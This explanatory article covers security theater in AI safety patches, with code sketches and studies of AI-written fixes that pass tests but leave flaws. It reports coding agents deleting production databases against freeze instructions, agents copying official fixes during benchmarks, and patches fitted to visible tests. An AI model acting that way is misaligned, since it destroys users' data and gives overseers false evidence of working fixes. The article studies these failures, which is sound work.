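# Security theater in AI safety patches and how reviewers detect it

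## What is security theater, and what is an AI safety patch?

Security theater is a measure that increases people's sense of safety more than their actual safety. An AI safety patch is a change offered as a way to reduce a stated harm from an AI system. It may change the model, the instructions the model receives, the code around it, or a filter on its inputs and outputs. Some safety patches are security theater. They look right to the people who approve them and pass the available checks, yet the harm stays about as likely as before. Such a patch is a cosmetic fix. A substantive fix has been shown to reduce the harm, and it is known how much it impairs normal use. The definition includes normal use because a filter that blocked every request would prevent the harm but make the system useless.

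### Feeling and fact

The phrase "security theater" comes from Bruce Schneier, an American writer on cryptography and computer security. Popik's *Security Theater* traces it to Schneier's 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, which applied it to countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". It became a popular description of the airport procedures introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) describes office lobby guards who check each visitor's photo ID, though nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor has one protects anyone. It also describes National Guard troops who stood in American airports for months after the attacks with unloaded guns.

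In the same essay, Schneier criticizes measures that fit the last attack too closely. Screeners inspect shoes because somebody once hid a bomb in a shoe, and they confiscate liquids because of a plot with liquid explosives. This works only if the next attackers repeat the method, and they can easily switch. Schneier contrasts these measures with how British police caught the liquid bombers, through ordinary intelligence work that would have succeeded whatever the target or the explosive.

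Schneier (2008) observes in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people can feel secure while in danger and feel afraid while secure. Anyone who wants the public to feel safer can therefore make them safer and hope they notice, or supply only the feeling and hope they don't notice the difference. People tend to notice when they have enough good and bad outcomes to learn from and when emotion does not cloud their judgment. A worthless burglar alarm soon shows up in the crime figures, but a national antiterrorism system is much harder to judge. If no attack came before it and none came after, the record is the same whether or not the system works. Many of the harms that AI developers worry about most are rare or have not happened yet, so judging a patch against them is more like judging the antiterrorism system than the alarm.

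Calm buyers with plenty of information can also choose badly. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) applies the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to security products. Sellers know whether a car is good but buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too, until mostly bad cars remain. Schneier's example is the Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker said that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords and that the French intelligence service had approved it. The Dutch site Tweakers.net took it apart and found that it had no self-destruct feature, its password check was easy to bypass, and it never encrypted the data.

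Schneier, a professional cryptographer, admitted that he could not tell whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better. Both companies advertised the same encryption methods and made the same promises. A secure stick takes longer to design and test and has fewer features, so it reaches the shops later and costs more. A buyer who cannot see the security has no reason to pay for it. Of more than a hundred firewall products that competed around 1990, the winners were easy to install and did not annoy their users. Magazine reviewers did not help much, since they tended to report what they could easily measure, such as how many packets of data a firewall handled per second. Warranties, independent testing, common standards and a maker's reputation all help buyers judge a product, though Schneier considered most of the signals available in practice mediocre.

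*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends some security theater. It describes a maternity ward where every newborn wore a radio tag that set off an alarm at the door. Kidnappers had taken about 233 infants in the United States over 22 years, during which there were some four million births a year. The risk was therefore roughly 1 in 375,000, compared with 1 in 145 for infant death from all causes. The tags did little for the babies' safety, but they were cheap and calmed parents whose fear far exceeded the danger. Seals on medicine bottles did the same after some widely reported poisonings, although a syringe can pierce them. On this view, even the soldiers with empty guns were probably a good idea, because they persuaded nervous people that it was all right to fly.

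This defense of security theater holds only where people are more afraid than the facts warrant, and Schneier adds that politicians and companies usually use theater to create unearned confidence instead. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* records an audience member's objection at one of his talks that if the danger later grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate the new threat. This is a serious problem for AI systems, whose abilities can change with each release.

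### Probative blindness

Schneier's audiences are mostly outsiders, such as travelers, parents and shoppers. Safety science, the study of how organizations prevent accidents, has a related idea that also covers insiders. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. ("Probative" means having value as proof.) They find it both in the history of accidents and in routine safety work. Such activities raise confidence in safety by more than the knowledge they yield. If an inspector would sign the same form whether a machine was sound or cracked, the inspector learns nothing about the machine from the inspection, even if the form is filled in carefully.

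Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer a broader explanation of how organizations come to do such work. They distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may also prevent injuries, but that is only part of its purpose, and an organization can do a great deal of it without learning whether injuries have become less likely.

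### Patches and the people who review them

In software, a patch is a set of edits to a program's source code that removes some lines and puts others in their place. Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read and reuse, and many accept patches from strangers. The stranger sends a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description, open to comments and review. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, then rejects the change or merges it into the shared code.

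Suppose a programmer builds an AI assistant that is meant to read only the files in a folder named "project". The code adds whatever file name the assistant supplies to the end of the folder's name and opens the result. On most computers, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so a request for "../passwords.txt" opens a private file outside the project folder. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets somebody make software do what its owners meant to prevent. An attacker might exploit it by hiding an instruction in a web page that the assistant reads. The request for "../passwords.txt" is a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw by triggering it.

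The root cause is the defect that makes the flaw possible. Here, the code never checks where the finished path leads. The two dots are only one way to trigger the flaw. A shortcut inside the project folder that points to a file elsewhere would also trigger it, with no dots in its name. A patch that works out the file's final location and blocks access to anything outside the folder prevents both.

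An automated test is a program that runs the software on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one. Many projects run all their tests on every pull request and show the result beside it. A test for this flaw would request "../passwords.txt" and pass if the software refused. A pass shows the maintainer how the software handles that one input but not how it handles the shortcut, and gaps like this are how a patch can look right and still fail.

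A maintainer reviewing a pull request with "security fix" in its title is in much the same position as the person choosing a memory stick. A clear description, passed tests and a contributor's good name are easy to see but can mislead, as the packets-per-second figure did in firewall reviews. Checking whether the patch removes the root cause takes longer. In Akerlof's market, the seller at least knows the car's condition, but someone who submits an AI-written patch may know no more about it than the maintainer does.

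### Where people make safety patches

Many patches change the software around a model. An AI agent is a model that acts by running commands on a computer, and ordinary code controls which files it can access and which commands it can run. If an agent deletes a folder by mistake, its developers might block it from writing outside a scratch area, or add a filter that blocks delete commands. Reviewers can read this kind of patch line by line and test the filter with their own commands.

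Other patches change the model. Training adjusts the vast set of numbers that make up a large language model, and no reviewer can read a change to those numbers the way they would read an edit to code. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, describe the usual cycle. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rank different answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its scores to steer the first model toward the answers people prefer. Testers then try to provoke harmful answers, which is called red teaming, and developers repeat the training on the prompts that succeeded.

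*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research on a training patch for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them. The patch, deliberative alignment, trains a model to take written safety rules into account as it reasons toward an answer. The researchers reported that it cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The paper recommends that the developer record the remaining risk as residual risk, and that a named owner either accept it or commit more resources to reducing it.

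Developers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it. They can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. They can also add a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence that classifiers make it harder to talk a model out of its restrictions. They also cite a formal proof that no filter can decide every case correctly.

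Spelda and Stritecky also use ordinary software to explain why a model's good test score is not a guarantee. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of routes through it, so ten branches allow 1,024 routes and thirty allow more than a billion. Nobody can test them all, so testers run a sample and predict the rest by assuming how errors are spread among the untested routes. A language model is at least as hard to test thoroughly because it accepts almost any text. Further training can also undo a model's earlier training, and they cite an experiment in which fewer than a hundred examples were enough to restore harmful abilities.

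A safety patch can also be a change to a company's stated procedures. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are published schemes that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues note that these schemes rest on voluntary commitments, whereas comparable levels in older industries tend to rest on industry standards. A company might, for instance, add a rule against releasing any model that could seriously help someone make biological weapons until certain protections are in place. At first, this changes only a document, and it makes people safer only if the company follows the rule and the protections work.

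A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When developers do it badly, it becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for advanced AI could become paper safety if developers write them after building a system and base them on a failure to find problems. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that surviving the test flights is only one part of the argument. Spelda and Stritecky are more suspicious of the companies, and argue that public statements about safety help to cover the gap between what the available tools can do and the guarantees that people want. Safetywashing means presenting work as a safety advance when it is not one, or is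 mainly something else.

### Evidence, not motive

Schneier's 2007 essay in praise of security theater defines it by the designer's purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His 2009 essay defines it by its effect, which is that people feel more secure but are not. The effect is the better test for safety patches, because a reviewer can rarely establish what a patch's author intended, and knowing the intent would not show whether the patch works.

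Honest people often write cosmetic fixes. Schneier remarks that anyone can design a security product they can't break themselves, and the same is true of patches. A programmer who blocks "../", reruns the proof of concept and sees it fail may sincerely report that the flaw is fixed. Conversely, a company might add a classifier mainly for good publicity and find that it stops most attacks.

A lack of evidence that a fix works does not prove that it is cosmetic. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, found little to no research on whether safety cases lead to safer systems, although regulators in aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries rely on them or their equivalents. Safety cases may well prevent accidents despite this lack of research. New AI safety patches are often untested too. Until someone tests a patch against the harm it is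 meant to prevent, it is accurate to call it "unproved", and a reviewer who calls it theater claims more than the evidence supports.

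## How can a safety fix look right and not work?

A cosmetic fix usually makes one demonstration of the flaw fail, and often nobody checks anything else. Programmers and AI systems both make this mistake, and its forms are simple enough to show in a few lines of code.

### Blocking one known input

The crudest cosmetic fix recognizes the proof of concept and refuses it. Suppose a website lets people upload pictures, and an attacker uploads a program called "shell.php", which the server then runs. A programmer adds a check:

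```
if filename ends with ".php":
    reject the upload
```

An attacker can get a file past an upload check by renaming it "shell.PHP". The check is case-sensitive, but some servers ignore case when they decide which files to run. CraftedSignal, a site that collects security warnings, describes this bypass in Flask-Reuploaded, a Python library for handling uploads. The library's developers had already issued a fix for the flaw.

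A list of forbidden inputs, or denylist, protects only against the inputs its author thought of. Some developers share AI models as pickle files, a Python format that can run hidden code when loaded. The security company Trail of Bits publishes a scanner called fickling that checks these files for references to dangerous modules. Its denylist lacked three modules from Python's standard library. According to a July 2026 entry in GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, the scanner labeled files that used them "LIKELY_SAFE" and reported no findings. GCVE lists 451 vulnerabilities that involve incomplete denylists.

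Web requests carry headers, labeled fields that sometimes contain secret keys. When a site redirected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to another site, the software removed four kinds of header and forwarded the rest, so it could send a key to the second site. According to GCVE, the fix uses an allowlist, which forwards only headers known to be harmless. This blocks headers that nobody anticipated, although it may also block a few that somebody needs.

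### Closing one of several routes

Langflow, a popular tool for building AI workflows, had a web address that accepted Python code from anyone and ran it. Attackers were exploiting this in early 2025, and the developers responded by requiring a login at that address. A researcher writing for HackerNoon later found that another address led to the same command, exec(), which runs whatever text it receives as code. In outline:

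```
validate_code(request):
    require_login(request)       # added by the fix
    exec(request.code)

build_public_flow(request):      # open to the public by design
    exec(request.flow.code)
```

GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) explains that visitors could send their own workflow to the second address in place of the one stored on the server. A login check cannot fix this, because the address exists so that people without accounts can run shared workflows. The root cause is that the server runs strangers' code without containing it. The 2025 patch was worth installing because it stopped the attack then in use, but it was a fragile patch, meaning one that blocks a known route to a flaw and leaves the root cause in place.

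AI systems write fragile patches too. *ContraFix* (2026) describes one that its repair system, also called ContraFix, wrote for GPAC, a video software package. The patch checked a table of video samples before one function added an entry to it. Other functions that changed the table needed the same check, but the proof of concept had used only the function that the patch covered.

A related mistake is to guard the place where a program crashes. The defect may be in a different function, which stored a bad value long before the crashing function tried to use it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that such a patch can pass every replay of the proof of concept and all the developers' tests, yet still let attackers reach the defect by another path. In trials of *P2Patch* (2026), a system that attacks its own repairs, the attacking component bypassed patches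 that had already been accepted in 41% of runs.

### A guard that never runs

A reviewer can find a sound protection in the code and fail to notice that the dangerous action goes around it. Customers of the hosting company Railway who deleted a storage volume from its dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Programs used a separate entrance, the application programming interface (API), where the delay did not exist:

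```
dashboard_delete(volume):
    schedule_deletion(volume, hours = 48)

api_delete(volume):
    delete_now(volume)
```

In April 2026 an AI coding agent working on software for PocketOS, a supplier to car rental firms, found an access token on disk and used Railway's API to delete PocketOS's database. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab acknowledged that Railway had already built protections against this and that the agent had bypassed them. Railway recovered the data and extended its existing 48-hour delay to the API.

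Sometimes the guard runs but examines the wrong thing. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, show a Java function that builds a web address by putting a value into a template. The function had the same "../" flaw as the file-reading assistant described earlier. The real fix looks for dots in the finished address. In an altered version, the check looks at the name of the blank that the value fills:

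```
new_url = template with {name} replaced by value

if has_dots(new_url): reject     # real fix
if has_dots(name):    reject     # altered version
```

Researchers created the altered version by having a language model make small changes to real fixes and keeping the changes that brought the flaw back. The two versions differ by one variable. Software that scores a patch by its resemblance to the official fix would rate the altered version highly, but a test that carries out the attack would show that it doesn't work.

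### A warning in place of enforcement

Earlier that month, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that the documentation described the command as permanent. That warning was accurate but could not stop a person or program that had not read it, whereas the delay Railway later added works whether or not they have read the documentation.

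Instructions to AI agents have the same weakness when the agent keeps the power to break them:

```
instructions = "Never run destructive commands unless asked."
agent.run(instructions, tools = [read_file, delete_database])
```

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reproduces what the PocketOS agent wrote afterward, when it quoted a rule against destructive commands and acknowledged breaking it. In a similar case reported by Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" while trying out Replit's agent. The agent still deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

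An agent's explanation of why it acted as it did is weak evidence of the actual cause. The missing databases are much better evidence that the instructions were not enough. An instruction may still make harmful commands rarer, by an amount developers can measure, but it is no substitute for removing the agent's permission to delete.

### Plausible patches and correct patches

Computer scientists studied the difference between passing a test and fixing a bug long before language models wrote patches. In the 2000s and 2010s, several groups built "generate-and-validate" systems, which make many small changes to a faulty program, run the project's tests on each version and keep the versions that pass. A patch that passes those tests is called plausible, while a correct patch also makes the program do what it should on other inputs. *PatchIsland* (2026) still uses "plausible" this way for AI-written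 security patches.

The developers of GenProg, the best-known system, reported early on that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Two later systems, RSRepair and AE, reportedly fixed 24 of 24 and 54 of 105 bugs from the same collection. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones.

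| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs. Most of its patches were not even plausible, because they gave wrong outputs on the very tests they had supposedly passed. The fault lay in the software that ran the tests. Programs return a number called an exit code when they stop, and zero conventionally means success. For libtiff, a library for handling images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked this number and ignored the image:

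```
result = run(patched_program, test_image)
if result.exit_code == 0:
    accept the patch             # nobody looks at the output
```

A program could pass the libtiff tests by returning zero, even if it produced a ruined picture. This let through 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's evaluation ran that script on the patched copy of the language. A bad patch could therefore break the test script, and the evaluation counted certain crashes as passes.

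Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and reran the system on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It generated 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all plausible but wrong. After the researchers added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced no patches. They suggested that the edits GenProg could make might not include a correct patch for most of the bugs, or that its search was too haphazard to find one.

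Long and Rinard's *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* gives some support to the second explanation. They examined two newer systems that had more edits to choose from. For each bug, they typically found at most one correct patch, while wrong patches that passed every test were orders of magnitude more common. A system that accepts the first patch to pass will therefore often accept a wrong one, unless something else guides its choice.

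These proportions do not carry over to language models, which can write new code, whereas GenProg could only copy and remove statements already in the program. The bug collection was also flawed, since 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what a program did. Not every automated system of the period failed. ClearView learned how a program behaved in normal runs and blocked departures from that behavior. When a hostile team attacked ten Firefox vulnerabilities, ClearView's patches stopped the attacks on nine, and Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct.

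### Removing the function

Nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to deleting a piece of code or returning early from a function. A deletion could pass because the tests covered too little. In a typical case, one test triggered a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so deleting the feature removed the bug without causing any test to fail.

Several deletions removed security checks. In one libtiff case, the program had a faulty check for numbers too large for it to handle:

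```
if size_overflows(image):        # also refuses some valid images
    return ERROR
```

One test used a valid image that the check wrongly refused. No test used an image that the check should refuse, so deleting the two lines made every test pass. The deletion also reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only delete or skip code, to test how far deletion alone could go. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, which equaled or beat each of the other systems. Deleting code is occasionally the right fix. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the human developers had also just removed a check.

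Security patches written by language models can subtly remove functions by refusing legitimate input along with the attack. *ContraFix* gives an example from OpenJPEG, an image program. Three numbers at the start of a certain kind of image file give its width, height and maximum pixel value, and a valid file may put them on one line or several. An AI-written patch blocked a malicious file by rejecting every file whose numbers were not all on one line, including many ordinary pictures. The reviewers found that 81 of 150 accepted patches from a rival system changed or rejected valid behavior in similar ways. Replaying the attack cannot reveal this damage, but a test with a valid multi-line file would.

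### Fitting the visible tests

A current coding agent can read a project's tests, run them, study the failures and revise its patch until they pass. This helps the agent find mistakes, but it also lets it write code for the test alone:

```
parse_date(text):
    if text == "2026-02-30":     # the date used in the test
        return ERROR
    ...                          # still accepts "2026-02-31"
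```

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written repairs, lists such test-specific rules as errors. Patches that passed the developers' tests but were still wrong made up 16.38% of the errors it recorded.

Hidden tests, which the patch's author cannot see while writing it, help to uncover fixes that look right but don't work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models' patches first had to pass visible tests written by AI, and the researchers then applied hidden ones. Before revision, 229 of Claude's patches passed the visible tests, and 50 of these failed the hidden ones. After repeated revision against the visible tests, 251 passed and 64 of these failed the hidden ones, a net increase of 22 accepted patches and 14 failures. GPT-4o's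 results were similar, with 22 more accepted patches and 13 more failures. Revision slightly increased the number of good patches, but failures made up more than half of the net increase in accepted patches.

When the same model writes a patch and its test, it can misread the bug report the same way in both. The patch then passes because the test is based on the same mistake. Wu and colleagues therefore treat where a test came from, and whether the patch's author could see it, as part of the evidence.

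### Human patches with the same faults

Inexperienced programmers also fit patches to tests, as Wu and colleagues note from earlier work on small programs. The best record of incomplete patches by experienced programmers comes from Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) reported that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected that year were closely related to publicly known flaws. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 of 18 for 2022 as of June 15, and judged that more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days. The full-year figure in Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) was 17 of 41.

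These counts cover only flaws that attackers used and somebody caught, so they do not show what share of all patches fail. They also include cases in which the original patch had worked. For example, Apple fixed a Safari flaw in 2013, and a later change brought it back in 2016. Stone traced its return as a zero-day in 2022. Google also acknowledged that defenders might simply have become better at recognizing variants.

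Individual cases are clearer evidence because the code shows what went wrong. A flaw in Apple's iOS let an attacker supply a bad size for a block of data. The patch rejected sizes that were too large but set no minimum. In Windows, attackers could make a printing component copy data to and from memory addresses of their choice. Microsoft's June 2020 patch replaced the addresses in the request with offsets (distances from a starting point), but attackers could still choose where the data went by changing the offsets. A more complete patch in January 2021 checked that every copy stayed inside the message.

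A correct check can fail because it comes too late, as happened in FreeType, a widely used font library. After a 2014 report, the developers added a limit on the size of images embedded in fonts. But the code shortened each dimension to a 16-bit number, which cannot hold anything above 65,535, before checking it. A width of 65,537 became 1 and passed the check, and the code later used the original width to write the image into a space that was far too small. Attackers exploited this in 2020. The developers fixed it by moving the check before the shortening.

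Microsoft's Internet Explorer had the longest run of such failures. Its old JavaScript engine lost track of some variables and released memory they still needed. The same attackers exploited four versions of this mistake in about two years, changing only a few lines each time. One patch, from September 2019, did not even stop the proof of concept it was meant to address.

Stone considers a patch complete only if it is correct, so that nobody can exploit the vulnerability any longer, and comprehensive, so that it covers every place that needs the same fix. Stone found that vendors often blocked only the path that the proof of concept used.

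### Incentives to stop early

Several pressures encourage programmers to stop as soon as the demonstration fails, although the cases above do not show how much each one contributes.

Speed is the most defensible reason for a narrow patch. Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively, and names staffing, incentive structures and release schedules among the things vendors need to get right. A narrow patch can be a sensible stopgap during an attack, but it becomes a problem when the vendor closes the ticket and nobody returns to fix the root cause. A team that measures itself by closed tickets gets as much credit for a narrow patch as for a thorough one.

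Compliance deadlines can also make an incomplete fix look sufficient. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalog of flaws known to be under attack and gives federal civilian agencies a deadline for dealing with each one. It added the first Langflow flaw in 2025. An agency can meet the deadline by installing the vendor's patch, even if the patch doesn't fix the root cause.

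Outside researchers also have reasons to move on without checking a fix. Bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, mostly reward discovery. Stone observed that researchers often report a bug without checking how the patch works or looking for related attacks. For open-source contributors, a merged security fix is also a public credential, and a cosmetic fix looks as good on a profile as one that works.

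AI makes it easy to send a patch with a vulnerability report. On a security mailing list in April 2026, Lucas Holt urged people who publicize flaws to have their AI write a possible patch too, instead of leaving the work to a stranger. May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that simple, good-looking patches can hide serious security problems, and cited a 2006 change to the encryption software OpenSSL. A maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, had removed code that triggered warnings in a memory-checking tool. This stopped the warnings, but the code had supplied most of the randomness for secret keys, so for almost two years Debian systems generated keys that attackers could guess. Holt's complaint about overburdened maintainers is fair, but a ready-made patch only saves them from writing the fix, and they still have to check it.

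The AI models that write these patches often learn under a similar incentive. Developers commonly train coding models by rewarding attempts that pass tests. If a patch that deletes a check passes the same tests as one that repairs it, both earn the same reward. GenProg's search had this problem on a smaller scale. It scored each candidate by the number of tests passed, and for most bugs the original program already passed all but one, so deleting the feature behind the failing test was enough for a perfect score.

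## How often do AI-written security patches fail despite passing tests?

A study from October 2026 found that about a third of the AI-written patches that stopped a known crash failed a stricter check. Another, from September, put the share at about 45%. The rate depends on the model, the kind of flaw and how thorough the check is. Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, rated only 26% of AI patches as clean. That figure is better known, but it measures something different, and other researchers dispute it.

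### The crash and the maintainers' tests

Researchers at Northwestern University collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They ran AI-written patches against the input that caused each crash and against the tests that the projects' developers had added when they fixed the bugs. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that patches from the newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests.

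One of the bugs was in PHP. A patch could correct the faulty logic, as PHP's maintainers did, or it could raise an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. The second patch stops the crash but also breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, but only the first passes the test that the maintainers wrote for the fix. A failure in this study can therefore mean that the flaw is still there or that the patch broke something else.

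The Northwestern researchers call a patch that blocks the crash but leaves the flaw in place "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it leads people to think the problem is solved. This is too harsh as a general rule, since a narrow patch can stop an ongoing attack, as the first Langflow patch did.

Some recorded failures were not caused by the models. One agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark marked it wrong because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file. A hidden background check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made commands stall, which looked like the model struggling. When the researchers told the AI how to build and test the code, its success rate on the C and C++ bugs rose by 20 percentage points.

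### Agents that already had the answer

The Northwestern team also caught agents finding the official fix. One agent with web access downloaded it within its first four actions and later cited the page. Another searched the project's history for an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line. In an early version of the test software, an agent read a configuration file that pointed to the official patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly.

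The researchers thought it was reasonable for the agent to search the project's history, since a human developer would do the same. Finding an existing fix saves work on a real project, but in a benchmark it means the score no longer measures whether the agent could repair a flaw that nobody has fixed before. Pogorelec adds that the team reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and that all five built for agents failed to rule out at least one of nine such pitfalls.

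Cutting off the internet does not remove fixes that a model saw in training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, looked for signs of this in an older benchmark called SEC-bench, which contains 300 flaws in C and C++ programs. They gave each AI patch a score for its resemblance to the developers' patch:

```
score = 0.3 × overlap in short runs of code
      + 0.3 × the same overlap, with keywords counting for more
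      + 0.2 × similarity in the order in which the code runs
      + 0.2 × similarity in how data moves through it
```

The first two parts of the score compare the edits themselves, ignoring comments and keeping added lines separate from removed ones. The last two compare the code around the edits. The researchers counted a patch as memorized if it scored above 0.75. On average, 25% of the agents' patches did, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the faulty code and could not explore the project. They suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the old fix. A high score doesn't prove that a model recalled the fix, since two people might add the same size check in the same place because it is the obvious repair.

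### Flaws moved into unfamiliar code

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks on SEC-bench, which only checks whether the original proof of concept still works. Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to measure how much of that success would remain under a harder test.

A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and 81% of Codex's patches on SEC-bench changed one of them. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside these functions, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks edited a listed function. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component read them. The agent added a check to that component. Other routines could still crash on badly packed arguments, and some inputs now gave wrong answers without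 crashing the program.

PatchBench therefore uses only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. The researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of the same project, then renamed variables and rearranged the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They also wrote or corrected the reference fixes by hand and dropped cases where the official patch missed the root cause. This left 213 tasks from 32 projects. The share of apparently memorized patches fell almost to zero.

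To check each patch, they used fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of inputs in search of crashes. One fuzzer started from the original attack and looked for close variants, and typically found 33 new ones for each flaw. A patch had to withstand all the crashing inputs. It also had to give the same output as the reference fix on harmless inputs and pass the project's own tests. These are some of the results:

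| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all the crashing inputs | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash and 45.3% passed every check. Testing only the original crash also ranked the agents incorrectly. GPT-5's patches stopped the crash much more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash's but passed every check slightly less often. Atlantis, a specialized repair system from a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, did worse than the best general-purpose coding agents.

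Every agent failed the same 67 tasks. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, and 41 of them put a narrow guard near the symptom. Another 18 failed only the comparison of outputs on harmless inputs. The researchers examined all 18 by hand and found that none properly fixed the flaw.

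The researchers chose tasks in which the crash report points to the wrong place, so these rates do not describe ordinary flaws. Even among patches that passed every check, a manual review found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis left the root cause partly unfixed.

### The 1Password study

The most widely reported study of AI patches, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (short for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"), appeared in August 2026. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in Google Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's Gemini CLI coding agent and Spring AI, a library for building AI applications.

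The study used six flaws disclosed between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Hoodlet explained in an interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), that studies of older flaws can give an artificial sense of success because the fixes have since entered the training data. The official fix for each flaw also had to involve several files, functions or routes through the code, which makes these flaws harder to repair than most.

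Each model attempted each flaw 540 times, with 20 runs for each combination of nine prompts and three working arrangements. In the simplest arrangement the model wrote a patch in one go, in another it could revise after automatic checks, and in the third it explored freely. The prompts varied in how much information they gave the model and whether that information was correct. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to look up the official patch, which left 6,080.

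Claude and ChatGPT then each graded every patch, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behavior alone | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.4% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.4% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.1% |

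The last figure comes from a summary of the study by SANS, a security training organization, and the two above it can be calculated by subtraction from published totals. The last three rows add up to the 53.9% that appeared in many headlines.

Some patches in the first two rows were also fragile because they left the dangerous operation in place. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the company's revised account, puts the share at more than a third. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet estimated that about 17% of patches remained once the fragile ones were excluded.

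### The Spring AI patch, step by step

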